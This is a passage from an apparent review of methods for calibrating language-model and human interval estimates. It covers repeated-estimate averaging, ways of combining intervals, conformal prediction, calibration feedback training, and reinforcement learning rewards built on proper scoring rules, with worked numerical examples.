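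The usual measure of calibration can't detect this. Suppose a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and 60 of them are right. One prompt lowers its confidence to 60% on every answer, and another lowers it to 80% on the right answers and 30% on the wrong ones. The *Brier score* in the last column is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better.

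| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 90% | 90% | 30 points | 0.33 |
| Compliance | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0.24 |
| Useful doubt | 80% | 30% | 24 points | 0.06 |

Average confidence is 60% with either prompt, so both remove the overconfidence. But calibration error is zero with the prompt that produces the same confidence for right and wrong answers, and 24 points with the one that produces confidence levels that separate them perfectly. Chhikara relied mainly on calibration error, as did Xu and colleagues, so their results don't show how much of the improvement was compliance.

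A better check is to pair every right answer with every wrong one and count how often the right one has the higher confidence. Lowering all the ratings without changing their order doesn't affect this count. A prompt that brings out real doubts should raise the count.

With intervals, the test is the same as for imitation, which is whether widening increases with relative error. It would also help to push the model in both directions. A researcher could collect 90% intervals for a large set of questions on one subject and then show each interval to the model again in four separate conversations. In each, the model would give a new interval after a different task:

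1. It writes one specific reason why the truth might lie below the interval and one why it might lie above.
2. It writes two reasons why the interval might be wider than necessary.
3. It writes two reasons why the interval is about right.
4. It restates the question in its own words.

Suppose two of the original intervals are each 100 wide, the first centered 20 from the truth and the second 150 from it. A model that just follows instructions might widen both to 200 after the first task and narrow both to 50 after the second. A model that can identify the less reliable estimate would widen the second interval much more than the first, and would narrow it less. The third and fourth tasks show how much the intervals change when the model simply answers again.

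A prompt that passes this test should also have to outperform uniform widening, because a model could correctly doubt a few of its intervals and still widen so many good ones that uniform widening would work better.

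## Combining repeated estimates

Someone who doubts a first answer can replace it with a second or average the two. Averaging usually brings the estimate slightly closer to the truth, even when the second answer is no better than the first. Intervals are harder to combine, because the obvious method, averaging the bounds, produces an interval about as narrow as the originals.

### What a second guess adds

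*The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) uses an example to show that averaging two guesses from the same person helps when they fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the true value is 100, guesses of 110 and 120 are off by 15 on average, and their average, 115, is also off by 15. If the second guess is 80 instead, it is still off by 20, but the average is 95, which is off by only 5. Vul and Pashler (2008) proposed that each guess is like a random draw from the answers a person finds plausible, so a second guess will sometimes fall on the other side of the truth.

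Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events, then unexpectedly asked for a second guess at each. Half simply guessed again. The others first had to assume that their guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and decide whether it had been too high or too low.

| Source of the second guess | Reduction in error from averaging | Guesses on opposite sides of the truth |
|---|---|---|
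| Same person, asked again | 0.3% | 8% |
| Same person, after considering the opposite | 4.1% | 14% |
| Another person | 7.1% | 18% |

The table may exaggerate the value of considering the opposite. The researchers used each student's median gain over the 40 questions, which is zero for anyone who repeats the first answer on more than half of them. Asking people whether their first guess was too high or too low, which is one of the steps, can also backfire. Gaertig and Simmons (2021) asked some participants this before their second guess in the nine studies, with 8,465 people, in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*. The question made people more likely to make a more extreme second guess. When the right answer wasn't extreme, averaging the two guesses then helped less and sometimes reduced accuracy.

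Still, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) list studies going back to 1932 that found some gain from averaging one person's guesses. The largest test came later, from a competition that a Dutch casino chain ran in three successive years. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analyzed almost 1.2 million guesses at the number of objects in a transparent container. They divided the error in a guess into three parts:

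error = bias that everyone shares + personal bias + random noise

Averaging one person's guesses removes only the noise, while averaging over different people also removes their personal biases. These biases varied about twice as much as the noise, so the average of unlimited guesses from one person would be only about as accurate as the average of single guesses from one and a half people, or about two counting what players learned between guesses. Averaging two guesses made at the same time reduced the squared error by 16% to 18%, compared with about 30% for two guesses made more than five weeks apart.

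Neither kind of averaging removes the bias that everyone shares. In 2015 more than 160,000 people took part, and their average guess was still 86% too high. That average was calculated on a logarithmic scale so that a few enormous guesses didn't dominate.

A better estimate doesn't by itself make an interval wider. Suppose someone's intervals contain the truth half the time and their errors follow a bell curve. Making the errors 4% smaller without changing the widths would raise coverage only to about 52%. Hu and Simmons also found with belief distributions that going over a question again doesn't necessarily make people less sure.

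### Three ways to combine intervals

Suppose a model answers the same question three times and gives 90% intervals of 40 to 60, 50 to 70 and 80 to 100. There are at least three ways to combine them.

One way to combine the intervals is to average the lower bounds and average the upper bounds. Another is to take the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound. A third is to pool the distributions, which can be done by treating each interval as a bell curve with 5% of its probability beyond each bound, averaging the three curves, and taking the 5th and 95th percentiles of the result.

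| Method | Interval | Width | Score if the truth is 70 | Score if the truth is 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the bounds | 57 to 77 | 20 | 20 | 87 |
| Pooling the distributions | 44 to 96 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| Outermost bounds | 40 to 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Averaging the bounds gives an interval whose width doesn't reflect how much the runs disagree. The averaged interval is 20 wide, like each of the originals, and would still be 20 wide if the third answer had been 800 to 820. Its interval score can never be worse than the average score of the originals, but averaging can lower coverage. If the truth were 55, two of the original intervals would contain it and the averaged one would not.

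The other two methods give wider intervals when the runs disagree more, which is desirable if runs disagree most where the model's estimates are least accurate. But if all three runs give the same interval, every method returns it unchanged.

Park and Budescu compared methods like these for combining intervals from different people. In one dataset, 95 German bank traders and finance students gave 90% intervals, which contained the true value 33% of the time for general knowledge questions and 22% for economics and finance questions. Averaging the bounds left coverage far below 90%, even in groups of 64. Using the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound raised coverage to nearly 100%, but made the intervals too wide to be useful.

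Park and Budescu proposed a compromise: take the 25th fractile of the lower bounds and the 75th fractile of the upper bounds. In groups of eight, this brought the 80% intervals that Soll and Klayman had collected to 81.5% coverage. But it overshot the target for business students whose 90% intervals already had 82% coverage, and the plain median of each bound did better there. So the right method depends on how overprecise the judges are. Finding that out requires a record of their past errors, which could also be used for uniform widening.

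### Repeated intervals from GPT-4o-mini

Bahaj and colleagues tried two of these methods on intervals that GPT-4o-mini had given in separate runs. This was the coverage, averaged over stated levels from 60% to 95%:

| Questions | One interval | Average of three | Outermost bounds of three | Outermost bounds of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company finances | 18% | 19% | 34% | 55% |
| Medical | 60% | 57% | 71% | 82% |
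| General | 68% | 65% | 76% | 85% |

The nine intervals came from a mix of stated confidence levels, but this probably matters little because the model gave much the same interval at every level.

Averaging three intervals barely helped on the finance questions and slightly lowered coverage on the others. Giving narrower intervals more weight was worse, reducing coverage on the general questions to 47%. That weighting would have made sense if the model's narrow intervals had been its most reliable.

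Taking the outermost bounds clearly raised coverage, whereas asking the model to improve on its earlier intervals had lowered it. But this method can never narrow an interval, so coverage could not fall. Bahaj and colleagues did not calculate interval scores or compare the result with uniform widening. If errors followed a bell curve, widening every medical interval by about a quarter would also have raised coverage from 60% to 71%, though a few very large errors would require more widening. Without the interval widths, it is unclear which method gives more coverage for the same width.

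### A theory of partial views

Epstein and colleagues theorize that repetition might work because a model's full belief about a quantity is a probability distribution, but each answer draws on only a random slice of it. The slice is a continuous stretch that holds a fixed share, β, of the probability, and the model treats it as the whole distribution.

Suppose β is 0.65 and that in one run the slice stretches from the 20th to the 85th percentile of the full belief. Asked for a 90% interval, the model leaves out 5% of the slice at each end. That is 5% of 65, or 3.25 percentile points, so the interval runs from the 23.25th percentile to the 81.75th. It holds 58.5% of the full belief, and would hold the same share wherever the slice happened to lie. In general, an interval at stated level 1 − α has

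coverage = β(1 − α)

provided that the full belief is itself well calibrated. At the 99% level, the same β gives 64%.

This explains why coverage levels off. Coverage can't exceed β, however high the stated level. For GPT-4o-mini, the formula gives coverage of about 59%, 62% and 64% at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels, and actual coverage was 63%, 59% and 64%. For the newer models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested on news forecasts, the 90% intervals would imply a β between 0.68 and 0.88.

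The theory predicts coverage poorly at lower confidence levels. It predicts that coverage will always be below the stated level, but Bahaj and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's 60% intervals on general questions contained the truth 69% of the time. The model could presumably recall some of those answers, and the theory describes quantities about which a model is uncertain. Even so, the theory predicts that coverage will rise by more than half between the 60% and 95% levels, and it didn't rise at all.

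If the theory is right, one can recover the full belief by asking many times. The method is to take the 5th fractile of all the lower bounds and the 95th fractile of all the upper bounds. A full belief that is spread evenly from 0 to 100 shows why this works. With β at 0.65, the slice is 65 wide and can start anywhere from 0 to 35. The lower bound is always 3.25 above the start, so over many runs it is spread evenly from 3.25 to 38.25. The 5th fractile of those values is

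3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5

which is the correct lower bound for a 90% interval. By the same reasoning, the upper bound comes out at 95. The general formula shows that β drops out:

(α/2) × β + (α/2) × (1 − β) = α/2

The first term is the part of the slice that the model leaves out, and the second comes from the slice's random position. The argument doesn't require knowing β in advance. The belief also doesn't have to be even, because the argument uses only percentiles.

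With the same evenly spread belief and a very large number of runs, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the bounds | 21 to 79 | 58.5% |
| Pooling the distributions | 15 to 85 | 70% |
| Outermost bounds | 3 to 97 | 93.5% |
| 5th fractile of lower bounds, 95th of upper bounds | 5 to 95 | 90% |

Park and Budescu's compromise closely resembles the last method but uses the 25th and 75th fractiles instead of the 5th and 95th. A handful of runs is too few to estimate a 5th fractile, but with 100 runs the lower bound would typically be within about one percentile point of the right place.

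Epstein and colleagues proved that their method works if the theory holds, but reported no test of it on a model. The 95% intervals from Bahaj and colleagues allow a rough check. Three random slices should, on average, spread over half of the available room, so the outermost bounds of three intervals should have coverage of β(1 − α) + (1 − β)/2. With β estimated from the coverage of single intervals, the formula predicts 60% for the finance questions, 79% for the medical ones and 82% for the general ones. The actual coverage was 36%, 71% and 76%. Repetition helped less than the theory implies on all three sets, as would happen if the runs shared errors.

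### Slices and small samples

The theory resembles the naive sampling model of human judgment, in which people assume that the few cases they remember are as spread out as all cases. In both, the judge honestly reports a partial view and isn't trying to sound informative. Both also set a maximum coverage, which is 60% for someone who recalls four cases. A slice with β at 0.65 is equivalent to recalling between four and five cases.

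The two theories predict different results when the judge evaluates an interval. A naive sampler who judged a true 90% interval many times, with fresh cases each time, would give answers averaging about 90%. A model that works from slices would average about 99%, because values near the ends of its full belief fall outside most slices. In the lifespan test by Michael and colleagues, models were underconfident about the widest ranges. Neither theory predicts this, but it fits slices even less well than small samples.

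The difference also matters for the remedy. Suppose a model works like a naive sampler and reports the full range of four cases as its 90% interval. The 5th percentile of its lower bounds would then lie near the 1st percentile of the full belief, and the combined interval would have about 97% coverage. The interval would be too wide because the smallest of four cases often lies far out in the tail, while a slice's lower bound can't lie that far out.

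Small samples reduce coverage somewhat in a system where researchers control the sample size. *PathFM* (2026) describes a forecasting model for series such as sales or temperatures, which generates many possible futures and computes an interval from them. Going from 32 futures to 1,024 raised the coverage of 80% intervals by 4 percentage points. But even with 512 futures, the larger version's 90% intervals contained the true value only 86.5% of the time. Hardly any of that shortfall can come from sampling when there are 512 futures, so most of it probably comes from the model's own distribution.

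### Errors that repetition cannot reveal

The proof by Epstein and colleagues shows how to recover the model's belief, but this is useful only if that belief is calibrated. If the full belief runs from 0 to 100 and the truth is 130, every run will miss, and a thousand runs will give a high-confidence interval of 5 to 95. The log-probabilities for GPT-4o-mini, which come closest to a full belief, suggest a problem, since the 99% intervals built from them contained the truth 90% of the time.

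*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a mistake *self-consistent* when a model gives the same wrong answer in its most probable reply and in all 15 randomly sampled ones. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that larger models make such mistakes at least as often as smaller ones.

Althoubi's experiment tested whether reasoning makes runs more alike. Two sizes of the Qwen3 model answered each question from five collections eight times, with the reasoning mode either on or off. In all ten comparisons, reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same question would match. For the smaller model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, that chance rose from 38% to 51%. The models were wrong less often when they reasoned, but when a reasoning model does make a mistake, asking it again is less likely to expose the mistake.

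Asking for several estimates in one reply cannot replace separate runs, because the model writes each estimate with the earlier ones in its context. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) gives an example in which a model judged how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. The model gave 2% when asked for one number, and 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5% when asked for five with weights, for a weighted average of 1.9%. On problems where Jhang could calculate the right probability, asking for weights as well as estimates increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points.

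Using different models should help more, as using different people does. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, had models discuss their estimates in small groups, on tasks that included visual estimation and sports forecasting. Mixed groups gained from the discussion, but groups of copies of one model did not.

But models from different developers also share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98%. Better models don't seem to solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree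 with each other when both were wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three other models all got the same six of 46 hard science questions wrong. That is a small sample, but when GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared a wrong answer, each tended to repeat it from run to run.

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, where a tempting wrong option can attract every model. Numerical estimates have more room to differ. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (Brenne and Meske, 2026) collected repeated estimates from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on eight problems, five of them rough calculations like those in the Science Olympiad. Combining estimates, whether from one model or from all three, reduced the average error by as much as 37 percentage points of the true value, so much of the error must have differed between runs or between models. Eight problems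 are too few to show how much of the remaining error all three models shared, and that shared error would still leave a combined interval in the wrong place.

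## Feedback, statistical recalibration and training

Comparing intervals with the true answers can expose errors that repeating a question can't, because every run shares them. People can learn from this feedback, an analyst can use it to correct later intervals, and a developer can use it to retrain a model.

### Feedback in people

In *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, Alpert and Raiffa asked participants for wider ranges and told them how overconfident people typically are. Block and Harper report that coverage of the 50% intervals rose from 33% to 43%. If errors follow a bell curve, participants widened their intervals by about a third but needed to widen them by nearly 60% to reach 50% coverage.

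Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 24 people sets of 200 general-knowledge questions, with individual feedback after each of 3 or 11 sessions. The participants judged how likely their answers were to be right, rather than giving intervals. They became well calibrated, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to others.

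Weather forecasters get prompt feedback on the same kind of question for years. Between April 1967 and March 1968, the US Weather Bureau's stated chances of rain differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 3 percentage points for the nearest forecast period and 5 for a later one. In an experiment a few years later, two forecasters estimated the probability that the next day's high would fall within fixed ranges of 5°F and 9°F, and they were consistently overconfident. But Murphy and Winkler reported in 1977 that when forecasters chose their own 50% and 75% temperature ranges, the ranges contained the actual temperature about that often. People can evidently learn to give calibrated intervals for a familiar quantity, though forecasters also have good data, so feedback may not be the only reason.

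Most professionals don't get such feedback, and some employers buy courses instead. Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested one on 70 Canadian analysts in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. The three-to-four-hour course combines repeated tests and feedback with several techniques. Analysts start from very wide ranges, imagine their answer is wrong and explain why, and compare a bet on each bound with a bet at known odds. Before and after the course, they gave 90% intervals for the populations of 20 cities and answered 20 true-or-false questions about which of two cities was larger.

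The intervals improved a great deal, but the published averages imply that coverage was still no higher than about three quarters. On the true-or-false questions, the analysts had been underconfident before the course, and it made them more so. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made people less confident in general and did not make them better at judging when to be confident. If so, it resembles uniform widening. The study had no control group, and it is unclear how long the effect lasts because most analysts took the second test within days.

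Some training does improve judgment by more than this. In *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), forecasters gave probabilities of political events in tournaments that ran for four years, and less than an hour of instruction improved their Brier scores by 6% to 11% over a control group. In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) treated calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones as possibly separate skills, and found that feedback on performance reduced overconfidence. Someone can become less overconfident without getting better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, as Kelly and Mandel's analysts seem to have done.

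### Why "make it wider" is unstable advice

Alpert and Raiffa saw that telling people to widen their intervals was not enough, because the right amount of widening varies between people and between questions. Someone who knows that people's intervals are too narrow may also have widened theirs already, in which case the advice makes them too wide.

Suppose a person's 50% intervals contain the truth 33% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve, widening the intervals by a factor of 1.56 brings coverage to 50%. If the person does this without saying so and an analyst then widens them again by the same factor, coverage rises to 70%. Neither can choose the right factor without knowing what the other has done.

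In December 2025 a statistician proposed getting round this by deliberately leaving the first step uncorrected. You make a guess, put reasonable bounds around it without thinking hard about the confidence level, and then stretch the range by a factor of about 1.5 to get a 50% interval. Tripling the 50% interval gives a 95% interval. For quantities that can't be negative, you stretch the ratios between the bounds and the middle, not the differences, so that the lower bound stays above zero. When the statistician tried this on the career passing yards of the American football player Tom Brady, a first range of 20,000 to 100,000 became 13,000 to 150,000. The true figure, 89,214, was already within the first range.

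The proposal's weakness is that people may not be able to keep the first step naive once they know what comes next. It suits a language model better, because the first step stays the same if the model and prompt do, and the model keeps no record of how an analyst stretched its last interval. An analyst can also ask the model hundreds of questions with known answers and measure how much its intervals need stretching, as conformal prediction does.

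### Conformal prediction, step by step

Epstein and colleagues started with questions whose answers they knew and measured how far each answer fell outside the model's interval. An answer inside the interval gets a negative distance, or zero if it lies exactly on a bound. Here are ten invented questions of the kind they used, with all numbers as powers of ten:

| Model's 90% interval | True answer | Distance outside |
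|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | 4 | −1 |
| 6 to 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 to 12 | 13 | 1 |
| 2 to 4 | 3 | −1 |
| 7 to 9 | 12 | 3 |
| 5 to 7 | 5 | 0 |
| 12 to 15 | 13 | −1 |
| 8 to 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 9 to 11 | 15 | 4 |

Six of the ten intervals contain the truth. In order, the distances are −1, −1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The next step is to pick one of them as the correction. For n questions and a stated level of 1 − α, it is the one in position

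k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

which here is 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, or the tenth. The correction is therefore 4. The model's next interval, say 4 to 6, becomes 0 to 10.

This works because, if the new question is the same kind as the other ten, its distance is equally likely to take any of the eleven places when all the distances are ranked. The chance that it isn't the largest is 10 in 11, or 91%, and in that case a correction of 4 is enough. The result doesn't depend on a bell curve or on how the model made its intervals.

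On the ten questions themselves, the correction reduces the average interval score from 22.1 to 10.1 because it removes all the misses. It also makes the average interval almost five times as wide on a log scale. For example, an interval from 10,000 to 1,000,000 becomes one from 1 to 10,000,000,000.

Ten questions are too few for most purposes. A 95% interval needs at least 19 and a 99% interval at least 99, because with fewer questions even the largest distance doesn't guarantee that coverage. The 91% is also an average over all the sets of ten questions one might have used. There is a 1 in 10 chance that a given set will lead to coverage below 79% on later questions. Coverage varies much less with several hundred questions, and Epstein and colleagues had 500.

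### What recalibration achieved

In their test, conformal prediction brought the coverage of all three commercial models close to the stated level. On average, interval scores fell by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at the 95% level and 59% at the 99% level. The gain grows because the models give nearly the same interval at every level, while the penalty for each power of ten by which an interval misses rises from 20 points at the 90% level to 200 at the 99% level.

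The corrected intervals were not necessarily useful. GPT-4o-mini's 99% intervals still scored 109 after correction, which means that either the intervals were dozens of powers of ten wide or the roughly 1% of answers they still missed were dozens of powers of ten away.

Hobor and colleagues used a version that takes the model's own interval widths into account. They divided each error by the width of its interval and found the right fractile of these ratios. They then multiplied the width of each new interval by that fractile to get how far the adjusted interval should extend on either side of the best guess. Suppose a model estimates 20%, with an interval from 18% to 22%, and the fractile is 3. The model's interval is 4 points wide, so the adjusted interval extends 12 points either way, from 8% to 32%.

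This raised coverage from between 9% and 44% to near 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and subject. The intervals typically grew by a factor of 4 to 10, as in the example, where the width went from 4 points to 24. Hobor and colleagues give the factor as 2 to 5, the typical range of the fractiles, but their formula puts the extra distance on both sides. They did not report interval scores for the corrected intervals, so it is unclear how much better these were overall.

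### What a correction learned from past errors cannot do

Conformal prediction works only when the new questions resemble the old ones. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage, for example, was much lower for population statistics than for news forecasts. If its errors follow a bell curve, its news intervals need to be about 1.6 times as wide and its population intervals about 3.5 times as wide. Applying the news factor to the population statistics would raise coverage only from 43% to about 63%. A new model version or a reworded prompt can also make an old correction wrong. Hobor and colleagues calculated a separate correction for every model, effort level and subject, and recommend at least 15 known answers for each.

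Even when the questions do match, conformal prediction guarantees only average coverage. If a model gives the same interval width for every question, but its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 on the easy half and 100 on the hard half, conformal prediction would make every interval about 256 wide. Overall coverage would be 90%, but practically 100% on the easy questions and 80% on the hard ones.

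The low coverage that Qin and Andriushchenko found for large numbers is an example of this. On quantities above 100,000, several models had coverage below 50%, which a guarantee about average coverage would hide. Nobody can sort questions by the true answer in advance, but one could sort them by the model's own estimate and calculate a correction for each group, provided each group has enough questions with known answers.

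A fixed correction also can't identify which answers are doubtful. In the example above, if the model's intervals reflected question difficulty, they would be about 33 wide on the easy questions and 329 wide on the hard ones. Overall coverage would still be 90%, but the average interval score would be 227, compared with 351 for intervals of equal width.

More elaborate versions can find some of this information in the record of past errors. *Retrieval-Corrected Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (2026) describes a method that sets an interval's width from the errors on similar past cases. It gave wider intervals where errors were largest, and its interval scores improved because of smaller penalties for misses, not narrower intervals. The method works on series of measurements such as air quality, where similar past cases are easy to find. They may be scarce for a language model that answers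 one question about ants and the next about company revenue.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can go further and train a model on its errors. If post-training makes models overconfident because it rewards correct answers regardless of stated confidence, an obvious remedy is to change the reward.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason, answer and then state its confidence, q. The reward combined correctness with the Brier score:

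reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model says it is 100% sure, it earns 1 point when right and loses 1 when wrong, for an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it says 60%, it earns 0.84 when right and loses 0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36. No other statement of confidence does better.

A model whose answer has probability p of being right maximizes its average reward by stating p, and that average is then p². This is higher for likelier answers, so the model should also give the likeliest answer it can find. The reward needs both parts, because with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect result by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

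Some proper scores, such as the logarithmic score, cannot replace the Brier score here. The logarithmic score penalizes a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and its penalties have no limit. A model that has a 50% chance of being right and reports 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It could earn exactly zero by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

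Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unrelated sets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

| | Calibration error, similar questions | Calibration error, other subjects | Right answer given more confidence than wrong one, other subjects |
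|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53 points | 40 points | 54% |
| Reward for correctness only | 37 points | 46 points | 50% |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 3 points | 21 points | 68% |

Guessing would give 50% in the last column. Lowering confidence uniformly would not change the figures in that column, so the training did more than make the model cautious. On similar questions, the model was almost as accurate as the one trained only to be correct (62% compared with 63%), and on other subjects it was slightly more accurate.

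Calibration was much worse outside the training subject than within it. The error fell by half, to 21 points, which is still large. The model's confidence in conflicting answers to the same question added up to about 100% on the training task and more than 100% on other tasks.

Training on mathematics gave a similar result. The new reward brought the error down to 10 points on mathematics and 25 on other subjects, compared with 26 and 49 with a reward for correctness alone. A short warm-up on example analyses of uncertainty improved calibration further but reduced accuracy on other subjects from 51% to 44%.

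Other teams have tried related rewards. *ConfTuner* (2025) proves that a version of the Brier score gives a model the right incentive when it states its confidence as one of a fixed set of values. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares several scores as rewards for forecasting. On 965 new questions, every trained version had a better Brier score and lower calibration error than the original model, and the version trained on the logarithmic score had the lowest calibration error. In forecasting, the question specifies the event and the model gives only its probability, so the model can't earn an easy reward by choosing a wrong answer.

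### Training on whole distributions

These experiments are about confidence in single answers. Qin and Andriushchenko point out that their interval score would make a natural training reward because it is proper. They did not try this, and nobody seems to have published a test of it.

The nearest work trains a model on the spread of its repeated estimates. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, argue that the usual reward, which penalizes each estimate by its squared error, teaches a model to give the same number every time. They score all the estimates for a question together:

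score = half the average gap between estimates − average distance from the truth

The average gap is taken over every pair of estimates, including each estimate paired with itself. The score is a version of the *continuous ranked probability score*, a proper score for whole distributions, written so that higher is better. Each estimate receives credit equal to the amount the score would drop without it.

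Suppose the truth is 5 and the model's estimates are 3, 4 and 8. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 9, so squared error penalizes the 8 most. Under the new rule, their rewards are 0.11, 0.36 and 0.36. The 8 gets the same reward as the 4, despite being further from the truth, because it is the only estimate that is too high. The 3 gets less because it adds little to what the 4 already provides.

Park and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model in this way to predict how fast programs run, how much memory they use, and three properties of molecules. To get intervals, they sampled 32 estimates for each new case and rescaled their spread using past errors. Coverage of the resulting 90% intervals was off by 3 percentage points on average, compared with 15 for a model trained on example answers and 42 for one trained on squared error, both with the same rescaling.

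The spread of the new model's estimates also matched its errors more closely, and its average estimates were more accurate. Rewarding variety alone did not have the same effect. These tests used new cases of the tasks the model had trained on, so they show little about how it would handle other quantities.

*GPU Forecasters* (2026) combines this kind of reward with something like SPIES. The model assigns probabilities to ranges of possible speedups for a program, and the reward penalizes probability placed far from the correct range more than probability placed near it. Such training would push the model toward honest probabilities, while a person moving sliders for a small bonus has little incentive to give them.

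### Choosing between the methods

Elicitation, recalibration and training differ mainly in what they require:

| | Elicitation | Conformal prediction | Training with a proper score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers needed | None, except to check that it works | Dozens to hundreds | Thousands |
| Access needed | Prompts, and sometimes log-probabilities | Only the intervals | The model's weights |
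| Extra cost for each new question | From a few words to a hundred runs | Almost none | A somewhat longer answer |
| New kinds of question | Usable, but the effect may change | The guarantee no longer holds | Part of the gain remains |
| Model's own later decisions | Might change within the conversation | Do not change | Might change |

Elicitation has a clear advantage when no similar past questions are available. Epstein and colleagues recommend log-probabilities in that situation because they take little compute and need no record of errors, although the resulting intervals have no guarantee. For someone who asks the same model thousands of similar questions, conformal prediction also takes little compute, and it is hard to get better coverage with another method.

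Conformal prediction changes only the interval that the user sees. If a model orders supplies based on its own forecast, correcting the interval afterward won't change the order. An analyst could add the corrected interval to the conversation and ask the model to plan with it, but the model might not act on the wider range.

Training could in principle change the decisions as well, since it changes the model. Damani and colleagues found some indirect evidence that the trained confidence is useful for decisions. They asked the model each question many times and weighted each answer by its stated confidence, which gave more correct results than a simple majority vote. But their software did the weighting, so this doesn't show that the model itself acts more cautiously when it is unsure. A better test would check whether the model moves its estimates further towards safety after training, on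 a task like Mannes and Moore's temperature experiments.

### Whether elicitation still helps after recalibration

Recalibration removes any advantage that an elicitation method gets from making all intervals wider. If one prompt gives intervals exactly twice as wide as another, around the same best guesses, Hobor and colleagues' method turns both into the same final intervals. It preserves improvements in where the intervals lie or in how well their widths reflect the likely error. In the example with easy and hard questions, the two sets of intervals still scored 351 and 227 although both had 90% coverage.

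Epstein and colleagues also note, in general terms, that better starting intervals need smaller corrections and end up narrower. But they did not report how conformal prediction would change their log-probability intervals, which would have tested this directly.

Damani and colleagues provide the closest evidence on prompting, though for training and not recalibration. They asked models to analyze their uncertainty before stating their confidence, with and without the new reward. These are the calibration errors:

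| | Similar questions | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 37 points | 46 points |
| Same, with analysis of uncertainty | 34 points | 39 points |
| New reward, without analysis | 9 points | 26 points |
| New reward, with analysis | 3 points | 21 points |

The reward helped far more than the prompt alone, which helped a little. The analysis still improved the trained model, so elicitation can help even alongside a stronger method. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the combination, because the model had practiced writing such analyses during training. The analysis also made answers longer, by more than double on similar questions and by more than half on other subjects.

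Park and colleagues' result is stronger evidence that recalibration leaves room for improvement, since their model outperformed the others even after all of them were rescaled in the same way. However, they rescaled the spread rather than using conformal prediction, which would have brought all three models' coverage close to 90%. Interval scores would then have been the fairer comparison. The new model's spread followed its errors more closely, which suggests that it would still have scored better.

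Researchers could easily run the same comparison for the remedies from psychology. They could ask one model for ordinary ranges, separate bounds, SPIES and intervals given after it lists contrary reasons, using the same 1,000 questions for each method. They would use half of the questions to calculate a conformal correction for each method and compare interval scores on the other half. Repeating this with corrections based on only 20 or 50 questions would show whether the elicitation method matters more when known answers are scarce. No one seems to have run this comparison with models or people.
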